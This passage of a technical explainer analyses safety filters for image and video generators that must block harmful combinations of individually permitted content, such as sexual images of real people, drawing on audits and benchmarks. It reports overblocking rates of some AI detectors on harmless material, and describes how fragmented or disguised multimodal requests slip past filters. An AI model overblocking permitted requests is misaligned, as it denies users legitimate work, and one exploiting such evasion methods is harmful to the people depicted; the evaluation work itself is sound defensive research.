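If the rule also depends on consent, the formula has a third factor, $r_3$, the recall of the check for missing consent. No detector can tell from the image whether consent was given, so the provider has to assume an answer. Assuming that consent is always missing sets $r_3$ to 1 and keeps recall at about 81%, but the filter then treats requests with consent the same as those without it. If the provider assumes that consent is always present, $r_3$ is 0 and the filter blocks nothing.

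A user's declaration falls between these extremes. With the 11% recall from the previous section's invented example, joint recall would be 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.11, or about 9%.

### When the detectors make the same mistakes

Two detectors may both struggle with dark or blurry images, in which case their errors are not independent. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, uses a standard correction. In the notation used here,

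$$r = r_1 r_2 + c_r \quad \text{and} \quad f = f_1 f_2 + c_f,$$

where $f$ is the joint false positive rate on requests with neither attribute. The terms $c_r$ and $c_f$ are covariances, which are positive if the detectors tend to fire on the same requests. With positive dependence, the second test catches more of the cases that the first one caught and fewer of those it missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. That is good for the joint recall of a combination rule, because the two detectors waste fewer misses on different requests.

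The effect can be large when tests are mediocre. Böttcher and colleagues examined all 36 pairs from nine COVID-19 antibody tests, whose median sensitivities (the medical term for recall) ranged from 55% to 70%. On average, two tests both detected an infection 1.42 times as often as they would have if they were independent. The effect must be much smaller for detectors as good as those in the worked example, because their joint recall must lie between 80% and 85%. The filter therefore misses between 150 and 200 forbidden requests, however dependent the detectors are.

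The number of false positives is far less certain. Among the 881,000 requests with neither attribute, the detectors might never wrongly flag the same one, or the real-person detector might flag all 8,810 that the nudity detector wrongly flags. When requests with one attribute are included, the filter could block anywhere from 0 to 10,750 harmless requests, compared with 2,185 under independence. A photorealistic picture of an invented dancer in a skin-coloured leotard, for example, could easily trigger both detectors. If half of the nudity detector's false alarms on requests with neither attribute also triggered the real-person detector, the filter would block about 6,100 harmless requests in total.

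Detectors built on the same model are also likely to share mistakes. Cui and colleagues found that a single Gemini-based agent too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities, so they had a second agent check each identification before accepting it. Both agents had to agree, but they used the same Gemini model and so probably made some of the same mistakes. Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

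A provider should therefore measure the combined error rates on labelled examples, including enough examples of the forbidden combination. Some methods estimate errors without labels, from how often models agree, but they typically assume that the errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that these methods fail when models share errors.

Software can also do better than $r_1 \times r_2$, because a joint classifier can weigh all the evidence before deciding. If an image is unmistakably nude and the face falls just short of the real-person threshold, two separate detectors let it through, but a joint classifier could block it.

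### Attributes that belong to different people

The worked example assumed that every request with both attributes was forbidden, but a photo of a politician beside a nude statue has both and is allowed. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) quotes an automated safety judge that correctly described a picture as showing a nude female statue but still marked it as violating the nudity policy. If the nudity detector makes the same mistake and the other detector recognises the politician, the filter blocks the photo. With the example's recalls, it would block about 81% of such photos, and detectors with higher recall would block more.

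To avoid this, the filter has to work out which person or object each attribute belongs to. Vision researchers call this the binding problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, distinguish a list of the features in a scene from a list of its objects. A red square with a blue circle gives the same list of features as a blue square with a red circle, but the objects are different. They define the binding information in a model's internal representation $Z$ as

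$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $O$ records which objects are present, $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ beforehand, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known.

Huang and colleagues measured binding information, meaning which features belong to which object, in DINOv2-Large, an image model that represents a picture as both one summary vector and a grid of vectors for its parts. They used generated images of 18 coloured shapes and trained small classifiers to identify the objects from each representation. The best classifier recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary, while one that used the whole grid recovered 92.2%. A linear classifier on the summary recovered 14.3%, and almost nothing beyond what the list of features already revealed. A low-compute filter that applies a linear classifier to one summary vector per image would probably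 be bad at telling who is nude. These tests measure what information the representations contain, but a model may not use all of it.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also make binding errors. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them with 9,580 questions about groups of three to six similar things. A question might ask the colour of the top worn by the second person from the left. People made up 37% of the groups. A misbinding was a wrong answer that was true of another member of the group. Gemini-3.5-Flash made this error on 5.79% of questions, Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.31%, and the five open models on between 13.65% and 34.01%. In about four in five misbindings, the answer was true of an immediate neighbour, although in groups this small, random mix-ups would involve a neighbour about 60% of the time.

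Models can also attribute an action to the wrong person. In *CrossHOI-Bench*, Lei, Wang and Tan (2025) asked models what a particular person in a picture was doing. Between 20% and 25% of the wrong predictions from five open models described what someone nearby was doing. One model predicted that a defending player was throwing a ball, but the player was blocking it. Systems built specifically to detect interactions between people and objects made this mistake less often.

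Models can pass some binding tests largely without using the picture. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, replaced the pictures in one benchmark with plain grey images. Six models still answered 66% to 95% of the questions about parts and wholes correctly, presumably because no picture is needed to work out that a man wears trousers and not the reverse. Questions about colour depended much more on the picture, so this flaw is probably less serious for the tests by Xu and colleagues. But results for colour may not carry over to nudity, because a naked body in a clothed crowd may be easier to assign to the right person than a red shirt among blue ones.

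One remedy is to crop the image around each person and check the crops separately. Xu and colleagues found that cropping reduced misbinding by the open model LLaVA-1.5 from 34% to 15% on a subset of questions, but increased it for Gemini from 7% to 9%.

Another approach is to make the model go through the image one object at a time. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that a model searching for a coloured letter paid too much attention to objects that shared its colour or shape. They then trained models to give the position, shape and colour of each object before answering. This removed the binding errors on their test tasks and worked on new arrangements, where models trained to answer directly often failed. A filter could similarly list each person in an image and then judge whether that person is both real and nude. However,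 the training used artificial examples made for each task, which the researchers doubt would be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

Even an imperfect binding check could greatly reduce the number of permitted requests blocked. Suppose the service in the worked example also received 1,000 permitted pictures of real people beside nude figures. Without a binding check, the filter would block about 808 of them. A check that was right 94% of the time on both permitted and forbidden requests would reduce that to about 48, but would raise the number of forbidden requests missed from 193 to 241. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because many forbidden images show only one person, leaving no one else to confuse that person with.

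## How do generators and filters perform on harmful combinations of permitted things?

The error rates in the worked example were invented. In 2026, several research teams published measured rates, mostly for combinations of harmless objects rather than for sexual images of real people. In the most detailed study, TwoHamsters, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 image generators. They found that when a generator drew both parts of a harmful combination, the picture usually had the harmful meaning too.

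### The pairs and the requests

To find combinations, Zhang and colleagues had a language model suggest pairs while playing people of different occupations, religions, races, ages and genders, since the researchers might not know what every group finds offensive. Experts kept 51 pairs in six categories:

- hate speech and discrimination: 14 pairs, such as a mosque and a pig
- violence and physical harm: 12, such as a mask and a bank
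- regulated goods and restricted activities: 9, such as a child and a wine bottle
- public crises and other societal harm: 8, such as flames and Notre-Dame
- sexual content: 5, such as a banana and milk
- harassment and defamation: 3, such as Elon Musk and a trash can

None of the pairs combines a real person with nudity. The closest are the pairing of bathing with a camera, which suggests secret filming, and two pairs that ridicule Musk and Donald Trump. The audit therefore provides evidence about combinations in general, but not about how often a generator would produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

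Many of the pairs are also often innocent. Playing cards and chips could be part of a legal poker game, a child and a priest could be at a baptism, and a banana with milk could be breakfast. A generator that refused every request for these pairs would get a perfect safety score, but its users would have good reason to complain. The requests are less innocent than the pairs, because Zhang and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to express the harm through how the two things interact.

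The model generated about 100,000 candidate requests. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers used the image model FLUX.1 to generate a picture for each remaining request, and kept about 20,000 requests for which software could recognise the intended things in the picture. Three of the researchers then checked the pictures. Their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A vision-language model also assessed the harmful pictures, but the researchers had told it what harm to consider, so this check was not very independent.

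The final set has 5,851 requests for harmful combinations, 11,702 for single things, 500 for harmless combinations, and about 1,500 that involve uploaded pictures. All are ordinary requests, with no disguised wording.

### Drawing both things without the harm

Since a picture counts as a violation only if it shows both things, a model can look safe just by drawing badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore report two rates. Let $N$ be the number of requests for harmful combinations, $A$ the number of resulting pictures that show both things, and $H$ the number that show both things and are harmful. The defence rate and the conditional defence rate are

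$$D = 1 - \frac{H}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad D_c = 1 - \frac{H}{A}.$$

The first counts every picture that is not a harmful combination as a success, whatever the reason. The second considers only pictures that show both things.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, had a defence rate of 58.71%, mostly because it often failed to draw both things requested. Out of every 1,000 requests, it avoided producing a harmful picture about 587 times, but about 520 of those pictures were missing at least one of the things. It drew both things about 480 times, and about 413 of those pictures were harmful. The other 67 were not, so its conditional defence rate was about 14% (13.93% before rounding the counts).

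FLUX.1, a much more capable model, drew both things about 994 times in 1,000. About 984 of the 1,000 pictures were harmful, which gives a defence rate of 1.57% and a conditional rate of 0.93%. The two models' defence rates differed by 57 percentage points but their conditional rates by only 13, so most of the gap in defence rates came from the difference in drawing ability.

The other models followed the same pattern. Ranking the ten text-only models by how often they drew both things gives the reverse of their ranking by conditional defence rate, except for three pairs of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following makes models more likely to produce harmful combinations. But even the conditional rate may partly reflect drawing ability. A weak model could include both a syringe and white powder but place them so awkwardly that nobody would think of drug use.

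FLUX.1's result is partly due to how the researchers selected the requests, since they kept only those that FLUX.1 had drawn correctly and with the intended harmful meaning. But the main finding doesn't depend on FLUX.1, because CogView4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which weren't used in the selection, had conditional rates of just 2.39% and 3.09%.

The grader is a bigger concern. The researchers built an image classifier with separate outputs for the first thing, the second thing and safety, and trained it on TwoHamsters data. In that data, pictures with both members of a listed pair count as harmful and pictures with only one count as safe. The grader may therefore have learned to call a picture harmful whenever both things appear. If so, any model that draws clearly would have a conditional defence rate close to zero, even if its picture of a banana and milk was harmless.

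The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings for 500 pictures from TwoHamsters, but only 0.49 for 500 pictures from the dataset by Nie and colleagues, which contained combinations the grader had never seen. The results above all concern combinations it had seen, so the ranking of the models is probably about right, but the exact rates are less certain.

### Requests that include pictures

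Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-2 with three types of request, using 510 test cases for each. Users could describe both things in words, upload a picture of each and ask the model to fuse them, or upload a picture of one and ask the model to add the other.

| Type of request | Both things drawn | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |
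| Fusion of two pictures | 86.48% | 33.20% | 22.76% |
| Edit of one picture | 41.19% | 69.89% | 26.90% |

For text requests, GPT-image-2 did about as badly as open models with similar drawing ability. Playground 2.5, for example, drew both things 84% of the time and had a conditional defence rate of 5.21%. Any safeguards around GPT-image-2 apparently made little difference on these requests.

The 70% defence rate for edits is mostly due to pictures that lacked one of the two things. GPT-image-2 showed both things in 82% of harmless edits but only 41% of harmful ones. Refusals may explain part of the difference, but the published rates do not separate refusals from failed edits.

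The conditional rates were also higher for fusion and editing than for text. Filters probably have little to do with this, because Qwen-Image, which the researchers ran on their own computers, showed the same pattern. Its rates were 7.47% for text, 24.72% for fusion and 29.94% for edits. Perhaps a model that inserts an object into an existing picture is more likely to leave the two things side by side, without the interaction that makes them harmful.

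In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into several types of request, so that the intended picture stayed the same while the inputs changed. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures for 26.4% of text requests, 29.0% of edits and 34.8% of requests to combine two uploaded pictures. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 44.0%, 51.6% and 43.5%. Uploaded pictures therefore made harmful output somewhat more likely for GPT-5, whereas in TwoHamsters they made it less likely for GPT-image-2.

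The reason may be that each UniSAFE description contains an element that breaks the rules by itself. A text request has to name that element, so a prompt filter can catch it, while the versions with pictures split it into parts that look harmless. The TwoHamsters pairs have no such element in any version. A sexual image of a real person is more like the UniSAFE case. A text request for one usually has to mention both the nudity and the person, but an uploaded photo can show the person without naming them.

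Among open models, which did not refuse requests, rates of harmful pictures often fell when the task became harder. OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures for 55.8% of text requests but only 26.1% of requests to combine two pictures, presumably because it often failed to combine them. This supports Zhang and colleagues' distinction between safety and poor drawing. Lee and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.53 between image quality and harmful pictures, but with only four models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

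### Filters

Filters may detect harmful pictures that the generators produce. Zhang and colleagues tested seven individual filters and one ensemble on harmful pictures from FLUX.1 and a much smaller number of harmless pictures. The table gives the recall they reported and the false positive rates implied by their other numbers.

| Filter | What it reads | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
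| Stable Diffusion safety filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| nsfw-I | Picture | 0.60% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.46% | about 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.74% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.86% | about 1% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.93% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Prompt and picture | 92.10% | about 35% |

The first two filters unsurprisingly failed, because they look for explicit content such as nudity, which these pictures mostly lack. They might still catch a sexual image of a real person, because the nudity there is visible. Zhang and colleagues also examined how CLIP, a widely used model that relates pictures to text, represents the harmful pictures. CLIP placed them close to or between the harmless pictures of their parts instead of in a separate group. A filter that relies on such representations would have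 trouble telling the harmful pictures from the harmless ones.

The ensemble's recall is much higher, at 92.10%, but the test has more than ten harmful pictures for every harmless one, which hides most of the overblocking. Of every 1,000 pictures, about 921 were harmful and 79 harmless. NSFW-T caught about 765 of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 96.49%, so it must have flagged about 793 pictures in total. The other 28 were among the 79 harmless pictures, a false positive rate of about 35%. The same calculation gives the same rate for the ensemble.

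Harmful requests would be much rarer on a real service than in the test. If they made up 1% of 10,000 requests, the ensemble would catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 3,500 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The 35% false-positive rate is a rough estimate because the test included so few harmless pictures, but the true rate would have to be far lower for most providers to accept the filter.

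NSFW-T does not receive the picture, so its high recall also suggests that many requests are recognizably harmful from their wording alone. Tests of combinations often have this flaw. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examined a set of photographs, each paired with both harmless and harmful prompts. A simple classifier that received a blank grey image in place of each photograph still distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring between 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

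The remedy proposed there is to test all four combinations of a scene (safe or hazardous) and a request (to observe or to act), only one of which is unsafe. A filter that checks only the picture or only the words cannot reliably identify the unsafe combination. For sexual images of real people, the equivalent test would include nude and clothed images of both real and invented people. None of the audits discussed here includes such a test.

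### Tests with as many harmless examples as harmful ones

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about overblocking because its test includes 287 harmless sets of pictures as well as 287 harmful ones. One harmful set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose.

| Detector | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
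|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.57% | 99.30% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 16.38% | 96.52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.61% | 93.73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.06% | 81.18% |
| MiShield-8B | 91.99% | 90.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.08% | 67.25% |

The two dedicated safety products, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, allowed nearly everything. The general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were far better at detecting harm, but the more harmful sets they caught, the fewer harmless ones they allowed. In one case, GPT-5.4 mistook pictures of a hobbyist's exchange, showing collectibles, cash and handwritten records, for an illegal deal.

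MiShield-8B, which Lv and colleagues trained for this task, had the best balance, but it had the advantage of training on examples produced in the same way as the test. The three general models helped label the pictures before human annotators reviewed them, which may have improved those models' scores a little. OpenAI's moderation service was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to merge each set of pictures into one large picture for it. Merging lowered GPT-5.4's recall from 75.61% to 58.54%, so it probably explains some, but not most, of the moderation service's poor result.

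MiShield-8B performed worse on sexual content than on weapons, drugs or violence. Lv and colleagues attribute this to suggestive details that also appear in ordinary fashion and social scenes.

### Training on known combinations

If filters miss these combinations because their training data lacked them, training on examples should help. Zhang and colleagues retrained MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision in two ways. In one, they split the examples at random, so the same pairs appeared in training and testing. In the other, they trained on half of the pairs and tested on the rest.

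| Filter | Recall before retraining | Recall on known pairs | Recall on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the drop in recall on unseen pairs, which is a problem because new harmful combinations keep appearing. But recall on those pairs was still about three times its level before retraining, so the filters had learned more than a list of forbidden pairs.

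Some of that improvement may come from overlap between the 51 pairs. Flames are paired with a city and with a school, and a wine bottle appears in separate pairs with a car, a child and pills. A filter trained on one pair has therefore already been trained on part of any pair that shares an element with it. Combinations without this overlap could be harder.

Retraining also seems to have made MultiHeaded flag more harmless pictures. Its published scores imply that, after retraining, about 68% of its flags were correct on known pairs and about 50% on unseen ones. Before retraining, nearly all of its flags were correct, but that figure comes from the filter test, which had very few harmless pictures to flag by mistake.

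### Removing the combination from the model

The last defence in the audit was concept erasure. Zhang and colleagues applied nine methods to the image model SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most requests. Two of the nine only changed the instructions given to the model.

Without any of these methods, SDXL had a defence rate of 22.75% on those pairs and a conditional rate of 6.22%. KSCU, the method with the highest defence rate, raised these to 44.62% and 13.13%, but more than half of the requests still produced a harmful combination. Most of the improvement came from the model drawing both things together less often, in 61% of pictures instead of 81%.

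KSCU also damaged permitted content. SDXL's success at drawing single things fell from 95.93% to 91.32%, although its success with harmless combinations fell only slightly, from 89.80% to 88.24%. The largest loss was for pairs that had nothing in common with the erased one, where success fell from 88.52% to 71.41%. Zhang and colleagues count this as damage, but these were other harmful pairs from the audit, so losing them would hardly matter to a provider. The drop mainly shows that the method affects much more than its target.

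Nie and colleagues designed their method for combinations. Its defence rate was 37.57%, lower than KSCU's, but it left success with single things almost unchanged, at 95.44%. Its conditional defence rate was only 11.78%, so it also left most of the problem in place. These results may understate what erasure can do, since the researchers used default settings and developers had built most of the methods for an older model.

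### Sound and video

Newer generators accept text, pictures, sound and video together, which gives users more ways to combine harmless parts. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested four video generators with up to 11,024 harmful requests that covered every mixture of these inputs. In 1,450 of the requests, each input was harmless alone. Unlike the requests in TwoHamsters, these were written to hide their purpose. Half used known methods of disguise, and half spread a harmful event over a sequence of fragments.

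The table shows how often two of the generators produced the intended harmful video from these harmless inputs.

| Number of inputs | Requests | LTX-2 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,200 | 85.7% | 24.3% |
| Three | 200 | 77.5% | 44.5% |
| Four | 50 | 60.0% | 74.0% |

As the number of inputs grew, the rate fell for LTX-2, an open model, perhaps because it had more trouble following all of them. The rate tripled for Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, which could mean that its filters are worse at judging several inputs together. But the last row has only 50 requests, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

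Overall, Seedance 2.0 produced the intended video for about 29% of requests with only harmless inputs, compared with about 35% of those with at least one harmful input. When no input contains the harm, a generator has to create it by combining the inputs, and it may fail.

Jiang and colleagues also counted refusals separately for Seedance 2.0, which refused 3,804 of the 11,024 requests, produced the intended harmful video for 3,750, and made a video that missed the target for the other 3,470. Its safeguards therefore account for only about half of the requests that failed to produce the intended video.

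Filters had more difficulty when every input was harmless on its own. Two general-purpose filters that could read all four kinds of input caught 49% and 52% of the 725 requests that spread an event over fragments, compared with 74% and 86% of openly harmful requests. PerceptGuard, a filter that Jiang and colleagues trained partly on examples labelled both as separate inputs and as a whole, caught 92% of the fragmented requests.

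PerceptGuard also wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless requests, fewer than the other two. But these were harmful requests with the harmful inputs removed, so they were probably fairly easy to classify. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 42.52% of 428 pairs of text and pictures that looked suspicious separately but were harmless together, while the five other filters tested flagged between 56% and 78%. Such cases matter as much as the harmful ones for a combination rule, because the rule is supposed to permit them.

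Three experts watched every generated video, and all three agreed on 96% of them. Jiang and colleagues had also tried using three AI models as judges, but all three models agreed on only 62% of the videos. By majority vote, the experts found 76% of the videos harmful and the AI judges 49%. The AI judges often missed harm that depended on sound and picture together, so an audit that relied on them would have made the generators look much safer than they were.

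## Can a classifier judge the combination as a whole?

Zhang and colleagues tested seven individual filters, of which six received only the picture and one received only the prompt. A filter for a combination rule has to consider the parts together. It can compare the outputs of separate detectors, or use one model that receives all the parts. Developers have also tried lists of pairings already known to be harmful, and models that apply a written policy.

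### Separate detectors joined by a rule

In the simplest design, used in the earlier worked example, each detector scores the picture for one attribute, and the filter blocks the picture only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A developer can test or replace each detector separately, and can explain a refusal by citing the two scores. But if either detector misses its attribute, the picture gets through, so joint recall is roughly the product of the two detectors' recalls.

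A more forgiving version lets one detector's answer change the other's threshold. OpenAI did this for age in the first version of its video generator, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). A classifier estimated whether a request involved anyone under 18. If it did, and the user had asked for the video in words alone, OpenAI applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. (It rejected requests to animate an uploaded picture of a minor altogether.) If $s$ is the score for sexual content, the filter blocks a video when

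$$s > \tau_a, \quad \text{with } \tau_1 < \tau_0,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the under-18 classifier fires and 0 if it does not.

In OpenAI's tests, the under-18 classifier recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children, or 97.9%. Suppose that the detector for sexual content catches 95% of forbidden videos at the ordinary threshold and 99% at the strict one, and that the errors are independent. If the filter uses the strict threshold whenever the under-18 classifier detects a child, recall for sexual videos of minors is 0.979 × 0.99 + 0.021 × 0.95, or about 98.9%. If the filter blocked only when both detectors flagged the video, recall would be 0.979 × 0.99, or 96.9%.

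The whole gain comes from the ordinary threshold, which still applies when the age classifier misses a child. Sora had an ordinary threshold because OpenAI also blocked explicit content involving adults. A service that permitted adult nudity would have no such threshold, and its recall would return to 96.9%. Adjustable thresholds therefore work best on top of a blanket ban, which is the kind of rule a combination rule is supposed to replace.

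False alarms also matter less under this design, since a wrongly flagged text request only goes through a stricter filter. The classifier wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults, but 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other fictitious pictures of children, which OpenAI allowed if they were not sexual.

OpenAI similarly set stricter thresholds for nudity and suggestive content in uploaded images than in text prompts, and it tightened moderation further for uploads that included people. This comes close to a rule about real people, although the filter only had to detect a person in the upload.

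### One model for all the parts

A joint classifier receives the prompt, any uploaded picture and the output together, and returns a single verdict. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on an image generator, explains why the company used a classifier for both text and images. The words "image of a pig" seem harmless, but they become degrading next to a picture of someone from a marginalised group. Google used this classifier to measure violations while developing the model.

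OpenAI checked users' requests to the first Sora with a similar design. It customised a version of GPT for a few topics, including deceptive content, and gave the model the uploads, the prompt and the output in one call, so that it could detect "violating combinations across image and text". Such calls take time, but generating a video already takes several seconds, so OpenAI could run the checks without making users wait longer.

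For sexual images of real people, the upload may be the most useful of these inputs. A filter that has both the upload and the output can compare the faces and establish that the naked woman in the output is the clothed woman in the photo, even without her name.

The design fails when the user leaves out one of the parts. A photo edited on another service may arrive with no history, and a name the model has never encountered gives it little information. The verdict is also harder to explain than two separate scores, because the developer may not know which part of the evidence produced it.

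### A model that applies a written policy

A model can be given the policy along with the prompt and pictures and reason about whether they violate it, instead of learning a fixed category from examples. The policy can include exceptions that would be awkward to build into a score, such as permission for medical diagrams or for paintings in the background. In principle, a provider can change the rule by editing the policy's text.

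OpenAI's current image products use something close to this. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, a "safety reasoning model" checks the generator's text and image inputs and the picture it produces. OpenAI trained this monitor to reason about content policies, so it probably learned some of the rules in training, in addition to any it receives as text.

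OpenAI can add new rules to the same monitor. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the generator's infographics were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, which the monitor now applies to every input and output. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 such images and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards.

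A written policy does not supply missing facts, such as whether someone consented. The model also has to interpret the parts together, and it may give too much weight to the instructions' wording. Apple found both kinds of problem in the tests described below.

### A list of harmful pairings

*TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) instead stores known harmful combinations explicitly in a knowledge base. It covers hateful imagery, where an ordinary mention of a group becomes a stereotype when a prompt pairs it with a particular object or action. The knowledge base contains 49 concepts, such as Muslims and gay men, and 31 patterns that link a group to an action and a type of object. The researchers wrote seven patterns by hand and extracted the other 24 from collections of hate speech.

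The system rewrites the prompt, so the user usually gets a picture instead of a refusal. It first replaces slurs with neutral terms, then compares the prompt's structure with stored patterns and rewrites the whole phrase if one matches. For example, "A Muslim near explosives" becomes "a Muslim person walking through an airport". If neither step applies, the system checks whether the prompt is very similar to a stored concept.

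When the researchers replaced only the word for the group, 76% of the harmful patterns remained, compared with 8% when they replaced the whole phrase.

A second check takes place while the model is drawing. The image models in the study start from random noise and remove it in 50 steps. At step 46, the system turns a preview of the picture into a list of numbers $v$ and calculates

$$m = \max_c \langle v, \mu_c \rangle - \max_s \langle v, \nu_s \rangle,$$

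where each $\mu_c$ represents a harmful concept, each $\nu_s$ represents a safe one, and the angle brackets measure similarity. In practice, the system also adds evidence from the prompt to the first term. If the preview is too close to a harmful concept, the system goes back to step 18 and draws the rest again from the repaired prompt.

The patterns greatly improved detection on prompts with no openly hateful words. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, an average of recall and precision that is high only if both are high. Matching slurs alone gave an F1 of 0.41, adding the patterns raised it to 0.79, and adding the similarity check raised it to 0.81. The full system over-censored 12% of 200 harmless prompts. A small language model that rewrote prompts without the knowledge base removed more toxicity but over-censored 82% of the harmless prompts.

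The results for finished pictures are less certain. With both checks, average toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.21 for SDXL and from 0.28 to 0.10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These scores came from LlavaGuard, a classifier that caught only 47% of the harmful combinations in the audit by Zhang and colleagues. Three other evaluators ranked the methods in much the same order, so TIDIER probably did reduce harm, but the size of the reduction could be quite different from the one measured here.

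A list also misses anything that hasn't been added to it. When the researchers removed half of the stored terms and patterns, the F1 score for implicit harm fell from 0.81 to 0.58, while the score for explicit harm barely changed. They added a component that looks for unfamiliar harmful prompts and proposes new entries for people to review. It flagged 79% of prompts about concepts deliberately left off the list and 3% of harmless prompts. With half of the entries removed, the component raised the implicit harm score from 0.58 to 0.67.

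Pattern matching can also lead a system to change an innocent request. A prompt for a Muslim bomb-disposal officer beside explosives would presumably fit the stored pattern, and a picture of someone at an airport would not give the user what they asked for.

For sexual images of real people, the list would be very short, because a single pattern links a real person to nudity. Recognising when the pattern applies is difficult, because a knowledge base of stereotypes doesn't help determine whether an uploaded picture shows a real woman.

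### Training on matched counterparts

Giving a classifier all the parts of a request doesn't ensure that it uses them. If nearly every training prompt that mentions a certain actress is forbidden, the classifier can learn to flag any prompt with her name, whatever picture it describes. It will seem accurate until someone asks for an ordinary portrait of her, which it will wrongly flag.

The Hateful Memes dataset, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook released in 2020, was an early attempt to prevent this. It contains about 10,000 memes, each a picture with a caption. For many of the hateful memes, the researchers included a harmless counterpart that changed only the picture or only the caption. For instance, a compliment about someone's smell becomes an insult when the picture shows a skunk instead of a rose.

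These counterparts put a strict limit on any classifier that uses only one part of a meme. Suppose two memes share a caption, and only one is hateful. A classifier that receives only the caption must give both the same label, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, however well it processes language. The same limit applies to a classifier that receives only the picture, when two memes share a picture but have different captions. In 2020, the best model that Kiela and colleagues tested was right about 65% of the time on the whole test, compared with about 85% for people.

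A developer could build similar examples for a rule on sexual images of real people by pairing an editing instruction with a photo in one example and a sketch in another, then pairing the same photo with a harmless instruction in a third.

In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced such counterparts on a larger scale to train models that answer questions about pictures. Their dataset has 53,101 examples, including 10,115 pairs with the same question but different pictures, where only one combination is safe. One question asks how to configure "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a long distance, which would be ordinary beside a picture of camera lenses but alarming beside one of a rifle.

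An open model wrote the questions, and an image editor turned unsafe scenes into safe ones and safe scenes into unsafe ones. Without edits in both directions, a classifier could learn that visible traces of editing mean "safe". Three AI judges then voted on each combination, and the researchers kept a pair only if its two pictures got different verdicts. The labels may therefore contain mistakes that the judges share.

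Standard preference training shows a model two answers to the same request and teaches it to prefer the better one. Wu and colleagues added a comparison of the same answer beside two pictures. Let $y$ be a good answer to question $q$ with picture $m$, and let $m'$ be the counterpart picture, with which the safety label is reversed. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y; m, q) - r_\theta(y; m', q)\,]\big),$$

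where $r_\theta$ is the model's preference for the answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the training, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the answer more strongly beside the picture it suits. A helpful answer about lenses should thus become less likely when the picture shows a rifle.

On the unsafe requests in Apple's test, the training raised the share of safe responses from 77.8% to 98.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. But most of that gain didn't depend on the new comparison. When the researchers started from the same partly trained model and used an existing preference dataset instead, the share reached 97.5%. For the other two models they trained, the advantage over the best existing dataset was about half a percentage point or less.

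These requests were also all unsafe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues also report a better balance between safety and overblocking, which is where counterparts should help most. But only the picture changes within each pair, so a model could still get the pairs right by checking whether the picture looks dangerous and ignoring the question. Hateful Memes rules out this shortcut by varying the captions too.

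### Apple's test of joint judgement

In *VLSU*, an Apple study that first appeared in 2025, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge a picture and a text together. They paired 8,187 real photographs with written queries. Three expert annotators rated each picture, each text and each combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material, such as a history question about a disturbing photo, touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, and a model should answer it.

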